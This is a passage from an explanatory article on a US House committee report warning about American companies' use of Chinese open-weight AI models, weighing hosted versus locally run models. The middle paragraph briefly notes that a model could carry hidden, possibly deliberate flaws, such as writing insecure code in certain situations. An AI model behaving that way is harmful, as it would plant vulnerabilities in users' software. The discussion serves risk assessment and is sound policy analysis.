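The Republican chairs of two US House committees made the strongest official case against these models in a report, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as American companies that use Chinese models. They called the trend a security risk, warned that removing them later would take years, and recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

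The chairs and Stanford HAI largely agree on the adoption of Chinese open-weight models. Stanford HAI calls the models "unavoidable" in global competition in its brief, and the chairs acknowledge that businesses choose them because they are cheap, easy to customise and good.

The security argument depends on how a company uses the model. If the company sends its data to a service in China, it has to trust the operator and the government that regulates it. If it downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines, its data need not leave the building. The model could still have hidden flaws, such as writing insecure code in certain situations. Testing can find some of these, but nobody can rule them out without the training data, which fully open-source models include and open-weight models may not. American open-weight models that keep their training data secret have the same weakness,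 though an American agency may have less reason to fear that the developer added a flaw on purpose.

The chairs also recommend that the United States build up its own open models. Scientific American points out that Meta helped popularise the approach with Llama in 2023, and that OpenAI and Google now publish the weights of some models but keep their most capable ones closed. Chow and Chen's contrast between an open Chinese model and closed American ones is accurate for the leading products they compared, but it leaves out the open models that American companies also release.
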